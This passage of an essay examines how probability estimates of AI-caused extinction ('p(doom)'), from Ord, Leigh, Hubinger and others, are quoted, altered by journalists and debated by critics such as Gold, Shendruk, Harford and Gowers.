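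The exact risk of extinction hardly mattered for Newberry's purpose, which was to estimate how many people can be expected to live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years with 11 billion lives a century, about 110 trillion people will live. A one-time 19% risk of extinction would lower the expected number to about 89 trillion, and a 1% risk would lower it to about 109 trillion, but both numbers are enormous. Thorstad objects that if a 19% risk came back every century, the expected future would shrink to a few centuries. Newberry thinks long-term safety is likely enough that the early danger doesn't change the result much.

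Aird predicted in his *Database of existential risk estimates* that people would cite Ord's estimates the way they had cited the 2008 survey. Six years later, Leigh relied on both in consecutive sentences.

Leigh's summary of the 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a smaller change. He says that 41%, 47% or 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave "more than" a 10% probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment, but those are the shares who gave at least 10%. The difference matters because people who guess at probabilities often choose round numbers, and the shares include everyone who answered exactly 10%.

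Leigh is also rather one-sided about error. He points out that with so little evidence, the estimated risk may be too low, but it may just as well be too high. His better argument is that underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, since nobody can learn from an extinction and try again.

The lecture's case for spending money does not depend on the one-in-six estimate. Leigh takes it from the economist Charles Jones, who starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying would, by the same reasoning, pay about $50,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplied by the world's population, these sums justify a very large budget for reducing even a modest risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model it is worth spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and in his main version more than 8%, with no weight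 on future generations.

Leigh says he is not advocating a single policy, and he ends with broad priorities, such as taking prevention more seriously and asking how a new technology affects the risk of extinction. His lecture is good evidence that a serving minister quoted the number, but he describes no decision that changed because of it.

### "More than 10%" within a decade

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted by Harford). A colleague had just resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that other AI researchers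 backed the departing researcher's warning and that the Pentagon rejected it.

Harford wasn't sure why this post caused such a stir, since people inside the industry had said similar things for years. He suggested it might have been the timing, soon after the hack of Hugging Face.

Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. Ord gave 10% to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, while Hubinger gave more than 10% to the death of every human within ten. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure is about 1% a decade, so Hubinger's rate is at least ten times as high, for a narrower outcome. If the chance were 10% in every decade, the risk over a century would be 65%.

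It may be wrong to assume that either estimate spreads the risk evenly over time. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might put nearly all the danger in the next ten years, and so reach a total for the century not far above Ord's. It is unclear from Hubinger's sentence whether he meant this. There is also no evidence that he took his 10% from Ord, and anyone making a rough guess might choose that figure.

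The claim changed as people repeated it. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) dropped the "more than" and reported the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards. The sentence Harford quotes has no such condition. Adding it turns the figure into a business-as-usual estimate, and Hubinger's own forecast might be lower.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but then describes its estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". This shortens the period from ten years to about four, which makes the implied yearly risk roughly two and a half times as high. AI forecasters put the chance of even a far smaller AI catastrophe in that shorter period below 0.5%.

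Journalists also cited other people's estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists those of Elon Musk (around 20%), Hinton (10 to 20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10 to 25%) and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%), none with a time period. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, gives the same 10 to 25% as an example of the odds that AI will exterminate all of humankind.

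Scribner's article also has a chart of experts' estimates for catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The chart also gives 12.8% for false information, which makes it fairly clear that the experts were not estimating extinction, but a hurried reader might miss this because the article is about how AI could kill us all.

The term p(doom) makes such mistakes easy because people don't agree on what it means. Scribner says that some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Leigh defines it as the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists. Ord's figures show how far the definition alone can move the answer:

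| Meaning of p(doom) | Used by | Ord's p(doom) on that meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Scribner, in his general definition | 10% |
| Catastrophe follows, once advanced AI exists | Leigh | 20% |
| AI causes human extinction | Shendruk, Wright | At most 10%, never stated |

Two people could therefore hold identical beliefs and report p(doom)s that differ by a factor of two or more.

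### Hunches and what they are for

Critics in September 2026 mostly objected to the authority a percentage carries. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when somebody who leads alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert's estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks averaging many hunches only produces another hunch.

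Some of the people who give these numbers acknowledge that they are guesses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", although he gives 10 to 20% himself. Including that caveat is more honest than giving the percentage alone, but other writers mostly left it out when they listed his estimate.

Gold is right about how the number spread, since nearly every account gave Hubinger's job title beside it. Expertise in training AI to behave well is relevant to whether developers can keep control of it, but less so to whether governments would step in or whether an AI could reach every human. The objection to false precision is weaker here than for Ord's table, because "more than 10%" gives only a lower limit and Hubinger called it his personal view.

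Shendruk goes further and concludes that the figure is meaningless. If so, people who call the risk negligible are also relying on a hunch. She observes that religions have been wrongly predicting the end of the world for thousands of years. Those failures are weak evidence, though, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction.

She also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, and that somebody usually profits from the hype. She points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman almost $1 million. These incidents show that present harms are real and deserve attention, but her argument also depends on those harms getting more attention if Hubinger had kept quiet, and the database isn't evidence of that.

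Harford was more interested in what such forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention, to build a reputation and to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. He described a computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s but forgot to ask whether customers would want that power in the company's mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. In the same way, two governments could agree on a 10% risk from AI and have no idea what to do about it. Harford doubted that exchanging p(doom)s was a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation.

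One defence of the numbers is that a rough estimate is enough for policy debate. Leigh cites the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who collected estimates of p(doom) from zero to well above 10%. Without choosing among them, they argue that even fairly low values can justify more spending on safety. This addresses the complaint that nobody knows whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but not the objection of a sceptic who thinks it is one in a million.

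The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to make an argument that didn't depend on the overall probability of extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety, and says that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of a world population of a little over eight billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so people who disagree about p(doom) can accept it.

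The expected saving depends on what "by 0.1%" means. If mathematicians removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the probability would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, and the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives. The 0.1% is also a guess. Hubinger has not measured the risk of extinction, and nobody has measured how much a group of mathematicians can reduce it.

Gowers acknowledges his uncertainty and says he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular position. He also says that he uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean extinction caused by AI, so readers of his post will not be misled. But the term once covered every way humanity might permanently lose its future, from asteroids to dictatorship, and in such discussions it now refers only to extinction by AI.

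Worry about AI has changed what some people do. Gowers wrote his post after joining the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. By Gowers's account, neither man based his decision on a particular probability. Aird may be an exception, since he believes the 2008 survey influenced his change of career.
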